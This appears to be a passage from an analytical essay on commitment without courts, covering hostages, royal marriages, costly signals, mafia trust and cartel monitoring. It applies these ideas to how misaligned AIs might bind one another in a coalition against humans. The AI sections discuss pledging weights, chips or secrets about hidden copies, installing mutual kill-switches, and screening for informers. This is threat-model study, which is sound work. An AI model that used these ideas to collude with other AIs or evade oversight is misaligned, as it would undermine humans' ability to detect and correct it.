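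## Hostages, dynastic marriage and mutual vulnerability

Allies who have no court to enforce their agreement and may never deal with each other again can still bind themselves if each puts something he values in the other's power. A hostage, in this broad sense, is anything the giver will lose if he breaks the agreement. In the past it was often a relative, but it can also be money, a factory or a guilty secret. Hostages can work even in the allies' last dealing, where reputation fails, because the holder only needs to be able to inflict the loss after the betrayal.

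### How much a hostage must be worth

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) called hostages an ancient technique that game theorists ought to study. He thought they might be the only way for enemies to strike a bargain when neither can sue the other.

Suppose A and B each give the other a hostage worth *H* to its giver. Each returns the other's hostage if the other keeps faith and destroys it if the other betrays. If B keeps faith, A gets 60 by keeping faith and 90 − *H* by betraying. If B betrays, A gets 0 by keeping faith and 30 − *H* by betraying. In both cases, A does better by keeping faith when *H* > 30, the same threshold as for a fine. With a hostage worth 20, betraying gets A 70 if B keeps faith and 10 if B betrays, so both allies betray.

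Unlike a judge who imposes a fine, A has a stake in the quarrel, and it must itself decide whether B broke the agreement and then carry out the punishment.

Allies who can't find a large enough hostage may be able to reduce the temptation to betray each other by acting in small steps. In Schelling's example, two parties each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does. If they split the gift into many small payments, neither risks more than one payment on the other's good faith. If A and B could divide their venture into ten equal steps, betrayal at any step would bring only 3 more than loyalty, and a hostage worth slightly more than 3 would be enough. Conspirators would find it harder to divide a coup this way, because the early steps would warn the ruler.

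### Dear to the giver, worthless to the holder

Exchanging equal amounts of gold doesn't deter betrayal. Suppose A and B each deposit 100 in gold with the other, and B betrays a loyal A. B loses its own gold but keeps A's, so it ends up with 90, the same as if neither had pledged anything. A traitor who keeps his partner's hostage gains *v*, its value to him. The exchange therefore deters him from betraying a loyal partner only if *H* − *v* is more than 30. The best hostage is one that its giver values highly and its holder can't use, so a son may be better than gold.

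If the holder can use the hostage, the giver may also lose it without having done anything wrong. Suppose each hostage is worth 100 to its giver and 20 to its holder, and traitors never return hostages. Against a traitor, A loses its hostage whatever it does, so it is 30 better off betraying too. A should stay loyal only if it thinks B is more than 37.5% likely to do the same. Hostages of this kind can turn a little trust between allies into complete trust, but they no longer make loyalty the best choice whatever the partner does. The holder may also falsely accuse a loyal partner of treachery as an excuse to keep the hostage.

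Holding a hostage gives a traitor some protection, even if the hostage is worthless to him. If B betrays A while holding A's son, A may not dare to harm B's son. A neutral keeper would solve this problem, but the allies would have to find one they both trusted. If only A gives a hostage, B can betray a loyal A and take 90, leaving A with nothing.

The holder must also know what the hostage means to its giver. Schelling imagined a king who sends his daughter to his enemy's court but can't convince the enemy that he doesn't dislike her. In a deliberately extreme example, every American five-year-old would go to kindergarten in Russia, with each year's class arriving before the previous one left. Schelling saw no chance that America would then start a nuclear war against Russia, but he doubted that the Russians could be quite sure of it. He doubted even more that Russian children in America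 would restrain the Russian government, or that the Russians could convince Americans that the children would.

### Who carries out the threat

Killing a hostage after a betrayal does not undo the betrayal, and it ends whatever influence the holder still had over the giver through the hostage. A giver who expects the holder to realize this may not fear for the hostage at all. The threat to kill is more believable if the holder expects to take other hostages later and wants their families to be afraid, but then the arrangement depends on reputation again.

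In some arrangements, betrayal harms the betrayer without anyone having to decide to punish it. Schelling mentions enemies who drink wine from the same glass, and gangs who meet in places so public that neither could massacre the other and escape. He also describes narcotics rings that reportedly hired only addicts, who could not betray their employer without losing their supply.

Firms do something similar with their investments. Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) distinguishes the commitments that partners make to protect a relationship from the threats that a rival makes to gain an advantage, and argues that both appear mainly where someone has made an irreversible, specialized investment. Suppose a supplier builds a plant that can make parts for only one carmaker. Once it is built, the carmaker can demand a lower price, because nobody else will buy the parts. But if the carmaker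 has spent 40 on moulds that fit only that supplier's machines, it loses the 40 if it walks away, without anyone having to decide to punish it.

One reader of Williamson's article dismissed it because a hostage deters only if the holder would find it best to carry out the threat when the time came. The objection is correct about princes but applies less to moulds, which become scrap when the relationship ends, whatever the supplier wants. Moulds still do not solve the last-move problem, because after the final order they are scrap even if the carmaker has been honest. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, reworked the article's argument and maintained that firms govern their contracts mainly through private arrangements rather than in court.

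### Hostages in medieval Europe

Medieval Europeans used hostages to guarantee treaties, wartime promises and debts. Kosto (2012), in *Hostages in the Middle Ages*, stresses that people gave these hostages, whereas modern hostage-takers seize them. The holder could in principle kill the hostage if the giver broke the agreement, but holders rarely did so, even though givers often broke agreements. According to the Strange History blog post *Hostage Taking in Ancient and Medieval Times* (2012), Kosto found only about thirty killings, apparently among 1,500 cases.

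That is 2%, but a giver considering treachery needs to know how often holders killed hostages after a breach. If givers broke a fifth of the agreements, holders killed a hostage in about one breach in ten. At that rate, A and B would need hostages worth more than 300 if death were the only risk the hostages faced.

Hostages also risked injury and dishonour. *The State of Play* (Bennett and Weikert, 2016) introduces a collection of studies in which Alice Hicklin discusses hostages whom Cnut, the future king of England, disfigured. Their injuries reminded everyone who saw them what could happen if an oath was broken. Ryan Lavelle suggests that in early medieval England the loss of honour threatened hostages more than violence did.

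Hostages were also useful to their holders, which made them less like the ideal hostage. Under a treaty of 1209, King John of England received the two daughters of the Scottish king and kept them at his court, where their presence showed his power over Scotland. He displayed his Scottish hostages again at a feast in 1213. A holder who gains prestige from a hostage has less reason to return her when her father keeps his word. But holders could also gain from treating a hostage well. The Romans raised the sons of foreign rulers among the sons of senators, hoping they would return home as friends.

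John Marshal, an English baron, gave his young son William to King Stephen as a hostage during the twelfth-century civil war and then failed to do what the king demanded. The History Jar's *Medieval hostages* recounts that Stephen nearly hanged the boy but relented. In a verse biography of William, his father replies to the threat that he still has the hammer and anvil to forge better sons. The poet may have embellished the story. If the father did say it, he may have cared nothing for the boy, or he may have hoped to convince Stephen that killing him would be pointless. William later became a great lord, and when King John began to distrust him, the king took his two eldest sons as hostages. The History Jar suggests that this may be why the elder son joined the barons who rebelled against the king.

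We can't tell from broken agreements whether hostages worked. People probably demanded them where they trusted each other least, so agreements with hostages could have failed more often than others even if every hostage helped. The records are also thin, and Bennett and Weikert point out that a particular hostage is often known only from a single mention.

For more than two centuries, Japan's Tokugawa shoguns held the families of their regional lords hostage. From the 1630s they required the lords to spend part of their time in the capital, Edo, and to leave their wives and heirs there permanently. The shoguns gave no hostages in return, so this was a way to control subjects rather than an agreement between equals. It avoided several weaknesses of medieval hostageship. The shogun held every lord's family at once, the families lived in comfort, and an heir who had grown up in Edo left his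 own wife and heir there when he succeeded. But the hostages were not the only reason for the long peace, because the shogun was also far stronger than any single lord, and the lords spent heavily on travel and on their Edo mansions. The government let the families leave in 1862 and fell within six years, though it was already weak when it let them go.

### Royal marriages and war

Bennett and Weikert say that marriages between warring families served much the same purpose as hostages, with a person as the promise of peace. The American Economic Association, summarizing research on royal families, notes that princesses at foreign courts could also be representatives or spies. Catherine, a daughter of the Habsburg ruler Ferdinand, married the king of Poland and regularly reported to her father on her husband's dealings with Muscovy.

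In *A Network of Thrones*, Benzell and Cooke (2018) asked whether family ties between rulers prevented wars among Europe's Christian monarchies from 1495 to 1918. They combined records of these wars with the rulers' genealogies. For each pair of rulers, they measured how closely living relatives connected them, counting both births and marriages as links, and separately recorded how recently the two had a common ancestor.

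A simple comparison shows no consistent link between ties through living relatives and war, but rulers arranged many marriages to end or avert a war, so the couples often joined families that were unusually likely to fight. Benzell and Cooke instead studied what happened when someone who connected two rulers died, leaving out deaths with a plausible political cause, such as assassinations. Nobody chose the timing of the remaining deaths, so they show what happens when a tie weakens for reasons unrelated to a quarrel. For about ten years after such a death, the two rulers were less closely connected and more likely to fight. The risk of war did not rise when a ruler lost a close relative who was not an important link in the network, so grief or disorder at court probably doesn't explain the result.

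If two rulers' only connection is a marriage between their children, ending that marriage raises the probability of war between them by an estimated 9.2 percentage points. But Benzell and Cooke also found suggestive evidence that rulers with a common grandparent were more likely to fight, perhaps because both could claim the same throne. A marriage might therefore reduce the risk of war in one generation but increase it in the next.

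Benzell and Cooke also found that the percentage of monarchs with family ties tripled over the period, and they calculate that this growth can explain 48% of the decline in European wars. This is less convincing than the 9.2 points, because monarchs were losing power while their ties multiplied, and family ties can't restrain a monarch who doesn't control the decision to go to war. Of the 16 monarchies for which they give figures, 11 had a ruler with unlimited authority in 1816, and only two did in 1900.

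The study also does not show that marriages worked as hostages. Benzell and Cooke think that relatives carried information between rulers and so made bargaining easier. That would help with private information, but not with A and B's problem, which is commitment. Marriage may also have given two families a common interest in their grandchildren. If A and B each valued the other's gains more than half as much as their own, they would keep their agreement without any hostage. The deaths that Benzell and Cooke studied would have weakened all of these effects at once.

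The study measures war between two rulers, not loyalty between allies. Family ties could also spread a war. When Protestant nobles in Bohemia rebelled against the Habsburgs and chose Frederick V of the Palatinate as their king in 1619, his father-in-law ruled England, his brother-in-law ruled Brandenburg, and his wife's uncle ruled Denmark. All three states eventually entered the war that followed. The Spanish Habsburgs grudgingly helped their Austrian cousins.

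### Whole populations as hostages

Schelling argued that two nuclear powers have in effect exchanged their entire populations as hostages, because each can kill the other's people at home. On this view, a country that builds no defences for its cities is giving hostages, so an agreement not to build such defences might do more for peace than a ban on bombs. He also suggested that American troops in Europe, and perhaps even more their wives and children, served as hostages that made America's promise to defend Europe believable.

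This exchange restrains both sides only if each could still retaliate after a surprise attack. Otherwise one side could free the hostages it gave by destroying the other's weapons first. Schelling therefore wanted each side to protect its retaliatory weapons and to welcome the same precaution by its enemy. He also saw that inspection could weaken this protection, because weapons may survive only if the enemy does not know where they are, and an inspector who checks that they exist may learn their location.

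### What an AI could pledge

An AI that wanted to bind itself to another AI would need to pledge something that it valued, that it could not secretly replace and that its partner could still reach after a betrayal. Most of what an AI has is easy to copy. Suppose A gives B a valuable file, or even its own model weights, as a hostage. If A has kept another copy, it loses nothing when B destroys the hostage, and B can't easily verify that no other copy exists.

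A secret can serve as a hostage even if it can be copied, because the harm comes from disclosure. A could tell B about a flaw in its own defences, or about hidden copies of itself that its developers would delete, much as criminals exchange incriminating secrets. B could then punish treachery by informing humans. But if humans offer a reward for such information, B's temptation to betray A rises by the amount of the reward. The secret also stops working as a hostage once the coalition wins, because no human could then act on it.

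Computing resources can't be copied. If A depends on chips that B controls, B can cut A off. But the chips are probably about as useful to B as to A, so, like gold, they make poor hostages. If two AIs pledged equal numbers of chips, the pledges wouldn't deter either from cheating. Chips would be better hostages if B could destroy them but not use them. Anything that matters only to A's goals would also make a better hostage. Two AIs that want very different things might therefore find good hostages more easily than two rulers who both want land and money, if each could tell what the other really wanted.

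Two AIs might also leave themselves open to sabotage by each other, as the nuclear powers left their cities open to attack. Each could let the other install a way to disable its systems. This would fail if a traitor could remove the mechanism, or disable its partner, before the partner noticed the betrayal. Software can move and change much faster than a city can, so the threat might not last long. Testing the mechanism would also be risky, since a test might show the other AI what to remove.

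People are easier to threaten credibly than AIs, because a person has no backup and often loves other people who would be easy to find. This vulnerability also lets people give hostages whose value nobody doubts. An AI could hold a human accomplice to his word by threatening his life or his family, but he would have little to threaten it with unless he controlled its hardware. Two AIs with safe copies elsewhere could not threaten each other this way. An AI that cared about the survival of one particular running copy would be vulnerable much as a parent is, but a misaligned AI might not care about that.

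Today's AIs also run on computers owned by people, who can switch them off even if the AIs keep their agreements. If A expects a 50% chance of losing its computers whatever it does, pledging them puts only half their value at stake, so they would have to be worth more than 60 to A for the pledge to bind it.

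## Costly signals between parties who cannot inspect each other

A hostage can keep even a dishonest partner loyal. Allies who have nothing suitable to pledge can instead look for a partner who would stay loyal without a hostage. Suppose betraying a loyal ally would make B feel guilt as bad as losing 40. Betrayal is then worth 50 to B instead of 90, so B prefers the 60 it gets from loyalty, even in its last dealing with A. But A can't observe B's conscience, and a traitor would also claim to have one. If A gets 30 by calling off the alliance, 60 by trusting a loyal partner and 0 by trusting a traitor, it should trust B only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be loyal.

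B's actions may be better evidence of whether B is trustworthy than B's statements. A costly signal is an act that is worthwhile for a trustworthy party but not for an untrustworthy one, so it shows which kind of party B is.

### What a signal has to cost

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when such acts are informative. He imagined an employer who can't tell good workers from bad ones before hiring them. Good workers are worth 2 to the employer and bad workers are worth 1. A unit of education costs a bad worker 1 and a good worker 1/2, and makes neither more productive. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Either worker gains 1 from the higher wage, so a bad worker won't get the education if *y*\* is more than 1. The education costs a good worker only *y*\*/2, so he will get it if *y*\*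 is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the two groups and confirms the employer's belief that educated workers are the good ones.

Separating workers this way can leave both groups worse off. If three-quarters of the workers are good and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.75. If the higher wage instead requires just over 1 unit of education, good workers end up with about 1.5 after paying for it, and bad workers get 1.

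Allies face a harder problem than Spence's employer. Good and bad workers gain the same amount by passing for good ones, but a traitor gains more from trust than a loyal ally does. Being trusted raises a loyal ally's payoff from 30 to 60 and a traitor's from 30 to 90. B therefore can't prove its loyalty to A by burning money, because a loyal B would burn up to 30 to win A's trust and a traitor would burn up to 60. If B burns 20, it could be either, and if it burns 50, it must be a traitor. To prove loyalty, an act has to cost a loyal ally less than 30 and a traitor more than 60, so it has to be more than twice as costly for the traitor.

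A year of dull, unpaid work for a cause might serve as a costly signal of loyalty. The burden might be 20 for someone who believes in the cause and 70 for someone who doesn't, so a traitor who values being trusted at 60 would not do the work. But if the opponent adds 50 to the reward for betrayal, being trusted is worth 110 to the traitor, and he will do it. Criminal groups use a similar test when they make a recruit commit a crime that an undercover police officer could not.

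### Mimics

The sociologist Diego Gambetta calls a person who gives false signals a mimic. A taxi driver in a dangerous city has to decide whether the person hailing him is a passenger or a robber. A robber can smile, wear a suit and stand under a street lamp as easily as anyone else, so a sensible driver gives these signs little weight. He learns more from signs that are hard to fake, such as old age or a face he already knows. Spence calls features that people can't alter "indices" and those they can alter "signals".

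Mimicry may be rarer than its rewards suggest. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models a contest in which people look harder for mimics when mimics are common, and mimics are bolder when nobody is looking. Suppose A loses 6 by checking whether B is a traitor and 30 by trusting a traitor. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than a fifth of the partners who seem loyal are traitors. If the share were higher, A would check everyone, and mimicry would stop being worthwhile as long as mimics who are caught suffer for it. If it were lower, A would check nobody, and more traitors would pose as loyal. The share therefore settles at about a fifth. A bigger reward for treachery makes A check more often but leaves the share unchanged.

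If A would lose 300 by trusting a traitor, the share would be only 2%. In the model, the amount of mimicry therefore depends on how much its targets care about catching mimics, not on how much the mimics want to succeed. With moderately accurate detection, mimicry can be rare even during a genocide, when passing for someone else may save a life. Conspirators who would hang if they trusted an informer have a similar reason to check carefully, but their checks may be less accurate, because they can't ask many people about a recruit without exposing the plot.

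### Demanding communes

Members of nineteenth-century American communes worked for the common good and could easily have lived off one another's labour. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tests the theory that imposing constraints and rituals on members promotes cooperation by showing who is committed. It uses historical records of what 83 of these communes demanded of their members. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but secular communes that demanded more did not.

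The separating condition could explain the difference. A believer may find fasting or prayer easier to bear than a freeloader does, because he expects God to reward it. In a secular commune, giving up coffee may be equally unpleasant for the devoted and the lazy. *Why aren't we all hutterites?* develops a related argument by the anthropologist William Irons, that religious rituals are signs of commitment that are hard to fake.

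The records also fit other explanations. A commune that survives for decades has more time to accumulate rules. Strict rules might also work by making it harder to leave, since a member who has given up his property and his outside friends has little to go back to. His sacrifice would then serve more to keep him in the commune than to signal his commitment.

Religion itself may matter less than earlier studies suggested. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2019), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, studied 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they controlled for other factors. Survival depended on a commune's population, its age and whether it owned its land. This doesn't refute Sosis and Bressler, who compared communes by what they demanded of their members, but it shows that a simple comparison of religious and secular groups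 can mislead.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

A signal can show one party what the other is like now without changing what the other would gain by betrayal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops, or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer if they don't do what they said, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. According to *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010), scholars of international relations had often confused the two.

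If B spends a year working for the cause, the year is gone whether or not B stays loyal, and a B without a conscience would still gain 30 by betraying A. If B instead swears loyalty in front of people whose respect is worth 40 to it, it would lose more by betraying A than the 30 it would gain, so even a B without a conscience stays loyal. Sinking costs can therefore help only by revealing which possible partners are already loyal, and in the original table none are.

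In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, because this hurts a leader only if he breaks his word, while a sunk cost is lost either way. But tying hands also creates a greater risk of war, since two leaders who have both promised not to back down may have to fight. Conspirators often can't tie their hands in this way, because they have no public to make promises to. They can still sink costs, because only the partner has to see them do it.

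Even an honest signal can go out of date. Suppose B has proved that it has a conscience worth 40. If the opponent then adds 50 to the reward for betrayal, betraying A brings B 100 after allowing for its guilt, and B does so. Victory can also increase the reward for betrayal, and if B is a group, it may replace the leader who gave the signal. One partial remedy is a signal that the sender has to keep up. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the burden of doing so "installment costs" and gives the sustained verification of AI systems as an example. Such a signal provides fresh evidence for as long as it continues, but not about what the sender will do after it ends.

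### Reassurance between rivals

Signals can also help rivals who would both prefer peace but fear each other. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) models this problem and applies the results to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West. In the model, a state is trustworthy if it would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it. Any state suffers if it cooperates and its rival exploits it, but an untrustworthy state that cooperates also gives up the chance to exploit a cooperative rival. A trustworthy state is therefore willing to take bigger risks to cooperate, and taking them can show that it is trustworthy.

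Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model in a laboratory at Purdue University. The model has two rounds, which can have different stakes. In the second round, an untrustworthy player's payoffs had the same proportions as those of A and B: $0.67 for mutual cooperation, $1 for exploiting a cooperator, $0.33 for mutual defection and nothing for being exploited. A trustworthy player instead earned $1 for mutual cooperation and $0.67 for exploiting a cooperator. The first-round payoffs were the same amounts multiplied by a number *α*.

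The size of *α* determines whether cooperation in the first round identifies a trustworthy player. Let *t* be the chance that the other player is trustworthy, and suppose each player will trust only someone who cooperated in the first round. An untrustworthy player then does better to cheat at once if *α* is more than 2*t*, and to cooperate first and cheat when the stakes rise if *α* is smaller. A trustworthy player will risk cooperating as long as *α* is less than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), or at any stakes if *t* is at least one half. With *t* at one third, cooperation therefore identifies a trustworthy player when *α* is between 0.67 and 2. Kydd concluded correctly that suitable stakes exist however little the rivals trust each other, but with *t* at 5% the range is only from 0.10 to 0.11, so very suspicious rivals must set the stakes almost exactly right.

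Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. They paired players at random, told each player their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, and varied the first-round stakes, *α*, from 0.2 to 2. Among players who cooperated in the first round, the share who were trustworthy was under 60% at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd's model predicts.

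But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts. Averaged over all levels of initial trust, the best rate for such pairs was just over 40%. When each player had a two-thirds chance of being trustworthy, the model predicts that all such pairs will cooperate, but the best rate was 54%. Where trustworthy players could expect to gain by cooperating in the first round, 43% of them did not. Those who did not cooperate judged their partners correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who did. Political leaders might reason more carefully than students playing for a dollar, but they seldom know the chance that a rival is trustworthy.

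People may also resist signals that contradict what they already believe. *The Price of Peace* (2020) reports two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals were most likely to change the minds of the people who needed reassurance least, so the signals drove opinions further apart.

### Reading humans and reading AIs

Humans may still have an advantage in judging one another. Leskelä suggests in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that people could be much better at credibility and honesty than AI systems trained separately and by very different methods. All humans share an evolutionary history and have adapted to coordinate with one another. Leskelä credits the point to Richard Ngo. People know roughly what guilt, fear and love for one's children do to others, because they feel them too. Some signs of these feelings, such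 as blushing, are hard to control, which makes them more like Spence's indices than like signals. Two AIs with unrelated designs might not know which acts the other finds costly, and then neither could tell whether a signal met the separating condition.

This advantage is probably real, but it may be small. The Purdue students misjudged one another even though they were all human, but they played through computers and couldn't see or hear each other. Shared psychology also helps liars, because they can use it to work out which signs to fake.

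AI systems may also be less alien to each other than the argument assumes. Leskelä points out that copies of the same system, or systems that share some parts, might understand each other well. They could also vouch for others. If A trusts B because they share parts, and B trusts C because of their history together, A and C can make agreements through B. Today's leading AI models learn from much of the same human writing, which may make them more predictable to one another. But it also lets each of them easily imitate a loyal ally's words, so words alone would prove little.

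Costly signals that reveal loyalty are harder for AIs to find. Wasting computing time, like burning money, doesn't distinguish a loyal AI from a treacherous one, because both lose about the same. Misaligned AIs could try to expose an informer by asking it to harm humans, which might be harder for an AI that cares about them. But people running a decoy could let it commit minor offences to pass the test. Good behaviour in small matters wouldn't prove much either. Leskelä notes that most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they would do later.

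Leskelä expects that early AI systems might be bad at making credible commitments even if they surpass humans at most other things, and that their successors might redesign themselves to be easier to understand. AIs that could inspect each other would need signals much less. Until then, their main advantage might be interpreting signals correctly. They need not share the pessimism that cost some of the Purdue students money, and they could calculate which stakes would separate loyal partners from traitors. But that calculation depends on *t*, and two AIs that had never dealt with each other would have little evidence for estimating it.

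## How criminal groups and cartels enforce agreements

Of the human groups that researchers can study in any number, criminal groups and price-fixing cartels are probably the closest parallel to a conspiracy among AIs. They can't enforce their agreements in court and must work in secret, yet some last for decades, and police wiretaps and court files show how.

### Relatives and guilty secrets

An oath does little by itself to bind a criminal. Joseph Pistone, an FBI agent who spent six years undercover in the Bonanno mafia family, wrote that trust was scarce even among members who had sworn loyalty. Tommaso Buscetta, a Sicilian mafioso who became a state witness, recalled that members tended not to believe each other and were quick to accuse each other when something went wrong. Fear of violence deters betrayal, but violence attracts the police and unsettles other members, so a group can't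 use it too often.

In *Cooperation in criminal organizations*, Campana and Varese (2013) argue that relatives and shared knowledge of violence both serve criminals as hostages. A boss who gives an important job to his cousin knows where the cousin's family lives and can easily punish them. During a Sicilian mafia war in the early 1980s, killers murdered eight relatives of the mafioso Tommaso Buscetta, including two of his sons. None of the eight had any part in the mafia. Buscetta later testified, and more of his relatives died afterward. The earlier murders may have made it easier for him to talk, because he had fewer people left to lose.

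Criminals who know about each other's violence can hold each other to agreements because each could send the others to prison. Washington Monthly's *How Violence Is a Source of Trust* (2013) quotes Campana and Varese on a boss in the Camorra, the mafia of Naples, who told his men that each of them had to fire at least once when they committed a murder together, so all of them were guilty and each could inform on the rest.

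To test the idea, Campana and Varese used police transcripts of phone calls within this boss's clan and within a Russian mafia group that had moved to Rome. They studied 1,370 contacts among 51 clan members and 295 among 22 members of the Russian group to find what made two members contact each other more often. In *A matter of mistrust*, an article for the RCMP (Canada's federal police), Campana reports that members who shared information about violent acts were in touch more often. This was true even for work in which violence was no help, such as obtaining clean bank accounts. Relatives also had more contact, but kinship had a smaller effect, even in the Camorra clan.

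These results don't establish cause and effect. Two men who talk every day have more chances to mention a killing, but a man may also mention one only to people he already trusts. Frequent contact also doesn't imply loyalty, because an informer may call his partners as often as anyone else.

### Incriminating information in the laboratory

An experiment can separate the effect of a shared secret from the effect of existing trust. *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2019) reports one with 186 students in Bologna, who played a game that resembles a robbery. Two players each decide whether to take part. If either refuses, both get €4.50. If both agree, a coin toss decides who guards the loot. The guard can share it, which gives each player €6.50, or keep €8.50 while the partner loses €1. A selfish player who expects his partner to be selfish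 too would average only €3.75 by taking part, less than the €4.50 for refusing, so he stays out.

After eight rounds, Gambetta and Przepiorka classed the 94 students who had chosen to cheat at least three times as "hawks" and the other 92 as "doves". In later rounds, some students could fine a partner whom they knew to be a hawk. The fine cost the hawk €4, twice what a guard gained by cheating, and cost the person who imposed it €0.50. Two hawks could also threaten each other, because each could make his fine conditional on the other fining him.

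When the experimenters revealed everyone's label, hawks cooperated with each other more if fines were possible, though still much less than doves did. When students could choose whether to reveal their labels, only a minority of hawks revealed theirs, and those who did cooperated with each other about as often as doves did. Gambetta and Przepiorka had predicted that the threat of fines would make hawks more willing to reveal their labels, but it made them less willing. The hawks who chose to reveal their labels may have been unusually shrewd or cooperative, so the smaller improvement among hawks whose labels the experimenters revealed is better evidence that the fines themselves helped.

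Outside the laboratory, the police or an angry spouse would impose the penalty, so the partners do not have to pay for it. Gambetta and Przepiorka point out that this works best when the authorities act on tip-offs but discover little by themselves. Suppose B would lose 100 if it went to prison for an old crime, and a tip from A would make prison 90% likely. If the police would otherwise never solve the crime, B expects to lose 90 by betraying A, more than the 30 it gains. If the police already have a 70% chance of solving it, betrayal adds only 20 to B's expected loss, less than the 30 it gains, so B betrays. Offering leniency to informers weakens the bond further, because the partner who talks first may escape punishment for crimes that both committed.

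Sharing secrets is also risky for whoever confesses first, because he is exposed until his partner confesses too. Neither partner can prove afterwards that he has kept no copy of the evidence. Criminals who don't fear the authorities cannot use secrets and may need human hostages instead. A member of the Calabrian mafia who turned state witness testified in 1992 that Colombian cocaine traffickers and their Calabrian partners had sent each other people whose lives guaranteed the deals.

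### Paying for an arbiter

Criminals can also pay someone more powerful to punish cheats. Gambetta's 1993 book on the Sicilian mafia describes the mafia's main business as selling protection, including protection against being cheated in a deal, to people who cannot trust each other or the state. A cattle breeder told Gambetta that he and the butcher buying from him each expected the other to cheat, so both paid a third man a share of the price to make sure neither did. Washington Monthly notes that Gambetta found active mafiosi to be poor interview subjects, so he relied heavily on court records and testimony from former members.

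The economist David Skarbek found a similar service in southern California. The Mexican Mafia is a prison gang with perhaps 150 to 300 full members, according to a summary by the economist Alex Tabarrok, reposted on the blog Legal Insurrection. It taxes hundreds of street gangs, many of them larger than itself, at 10–30% of their revenue. Most drug dealers expect to go to jail eventually, and the Mexican Mafia can hurt them there, so it can threaten dealers who are still free. In return for the tax, it enforces deals, protects dealers' property and settles their disputes.

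The price seems reasonable. If an arbiter makes A and B keep their agreement, each gets 60 instead of 30, so each would pay up to half of its winnings for enforcement. A 30% tax would still leave each with 42.

Skarbek's evidence on the Mexican Mafia comes from federal indictments and other legal documents, and prosecutors may have made the gang look more orderly than it is. *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance* (Lessing 2018) notes that research on American prison gangs generally lacks systematic data on how they govern, especially outside prison. Skarbek's *The Social Order of the Underworld* describes gangs with written constitutions that regulate the prison black market and settle disputes. But when asked in Asterisk's interview *Why We Have Prison Gangs* how much of the fall in prison violence since the 1970s was due to gangs, Skarbek replied that there was not enough data to say.

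Criminal organisations also need arbitration to settle quarrels between members before they turn violent. Thompson (2022) argues that the American Cosa Nostra depends on a low profile, which benefits every member but which any member can ruin. A gangster who gains 10 by shooting a rival may attract police attention that leaves fifty colleagues worse off by 1 each, and he bears little of that loss himself.

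Conspirators against a ruler would have more trouble trusting an arbiter than drug dealers do. An arbiter for drug dealers earns a living from their trade and would lose that income by helping the police end it. An arbiter for a plot to seize power might earn only one fee, and the ruler could easily pay more than that for the plotters' names.

### How cartels watch their members

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high by limiting their sales or dividing the market among themselves. Each member can gain by secretly cutting its price to win the others' customers. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels had an average of 7.4 members, though one had 35. They lasted an average of 8.1 years, with a median of 7 and a range from 1 to 29.

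These figures may overstate how long cartels usually last, because an attempt that collapses within months may never attract a prosecutor's attention. They may also understate how long individual cartels lasted, since Levenstein and Suslow had to count from the first agreement that investigators could document, even where they suspected an earlier start. Their earlier review, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), found an average duration of about five years across a range of studies, though many cartels collapsed in less than one.

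Historically, the most thorough way to stop cheating was a joint sales agency. All members sold through one organisation, so none dealt with customers directly or could offer them secret discounts. Between the world wars, the American aluminium company Alcoa and its European rivals sold to Japan through a single distributor, which Alcoa's Canadian subsidiary controlled. None of the 81 modern cartels used such an agency, probably because it would have quickly attracted the authorities' attention.

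It is also unclear how much these agencies helped. Andrew Dick studied export cartels that American law permitted between 1918 and 1965 and found that those with a common sales agency had a median life of about 4.5 years, compared with 7.4 years for those whose members shipped separately. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that many of the cartels whose members shipped separately were not fixing prices, and so had nothing to quarrel about.

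About 80% of the modern cartels exchanged sales information to check for cheating, and about 80% assigned each member its own territory or customers. Assigned territories make cheating easier to spot. Hoffmann-La Roche, the largest maker of vitamin B2, could track its partner Takeda's sales through Japan's published export statistics, because Takeda was the only cartel member producing there.

Some cartels also paid outsiders to collect or certify figures that members might otherwise have falsified. Insulated pipe makers had their auditors certify their total sales and then exchanged the certificates. Fides, a Zurich trust company, collected regular reports on orders, output and sales from cartonboard makers and sent back the totals. A firm that knows the total can calculate its own share. If its sales fall while the total holds steady, it can infer that another firm is taking its customers,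 but it can't tell which one.

### Compensation and retaliation

Monitoring rarely shows whether a firm sold more than its quota because it cut its price or because its customers ordered more. If the other firms start a price war whenever their sales fall, they will sometimes lose profits punishing a firm that did not cheat.

A third of the cartels avoided this by agreeing in advance how to correct any difference. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that was still well ahead of its quota at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. Suppose producers A and B may each sell 100 tonnes at a price of 10, and each tonne costs 4 to make, so each should earn 600. If A sells 110 and B sells 90, A earns 660 and B 540. A then buys 10 tonnes from B for 100 and saves 40 by making 10 fewer tonnes itself, so both end up with 600 and nobody has to decide whether A cheated. If A won the extra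 customers by cutting its price to 9, it ends up with less than 600.

A could still refuse to buy the 10 tonnes, and no court would force it to. But refusing would gain it only 60, and all its partners would know that it had broken the agreement. Without the scheme, they could suspect a breach but not prove it. Cartels usually preferred purchases to side payments in cash, which would have been more incriminating.

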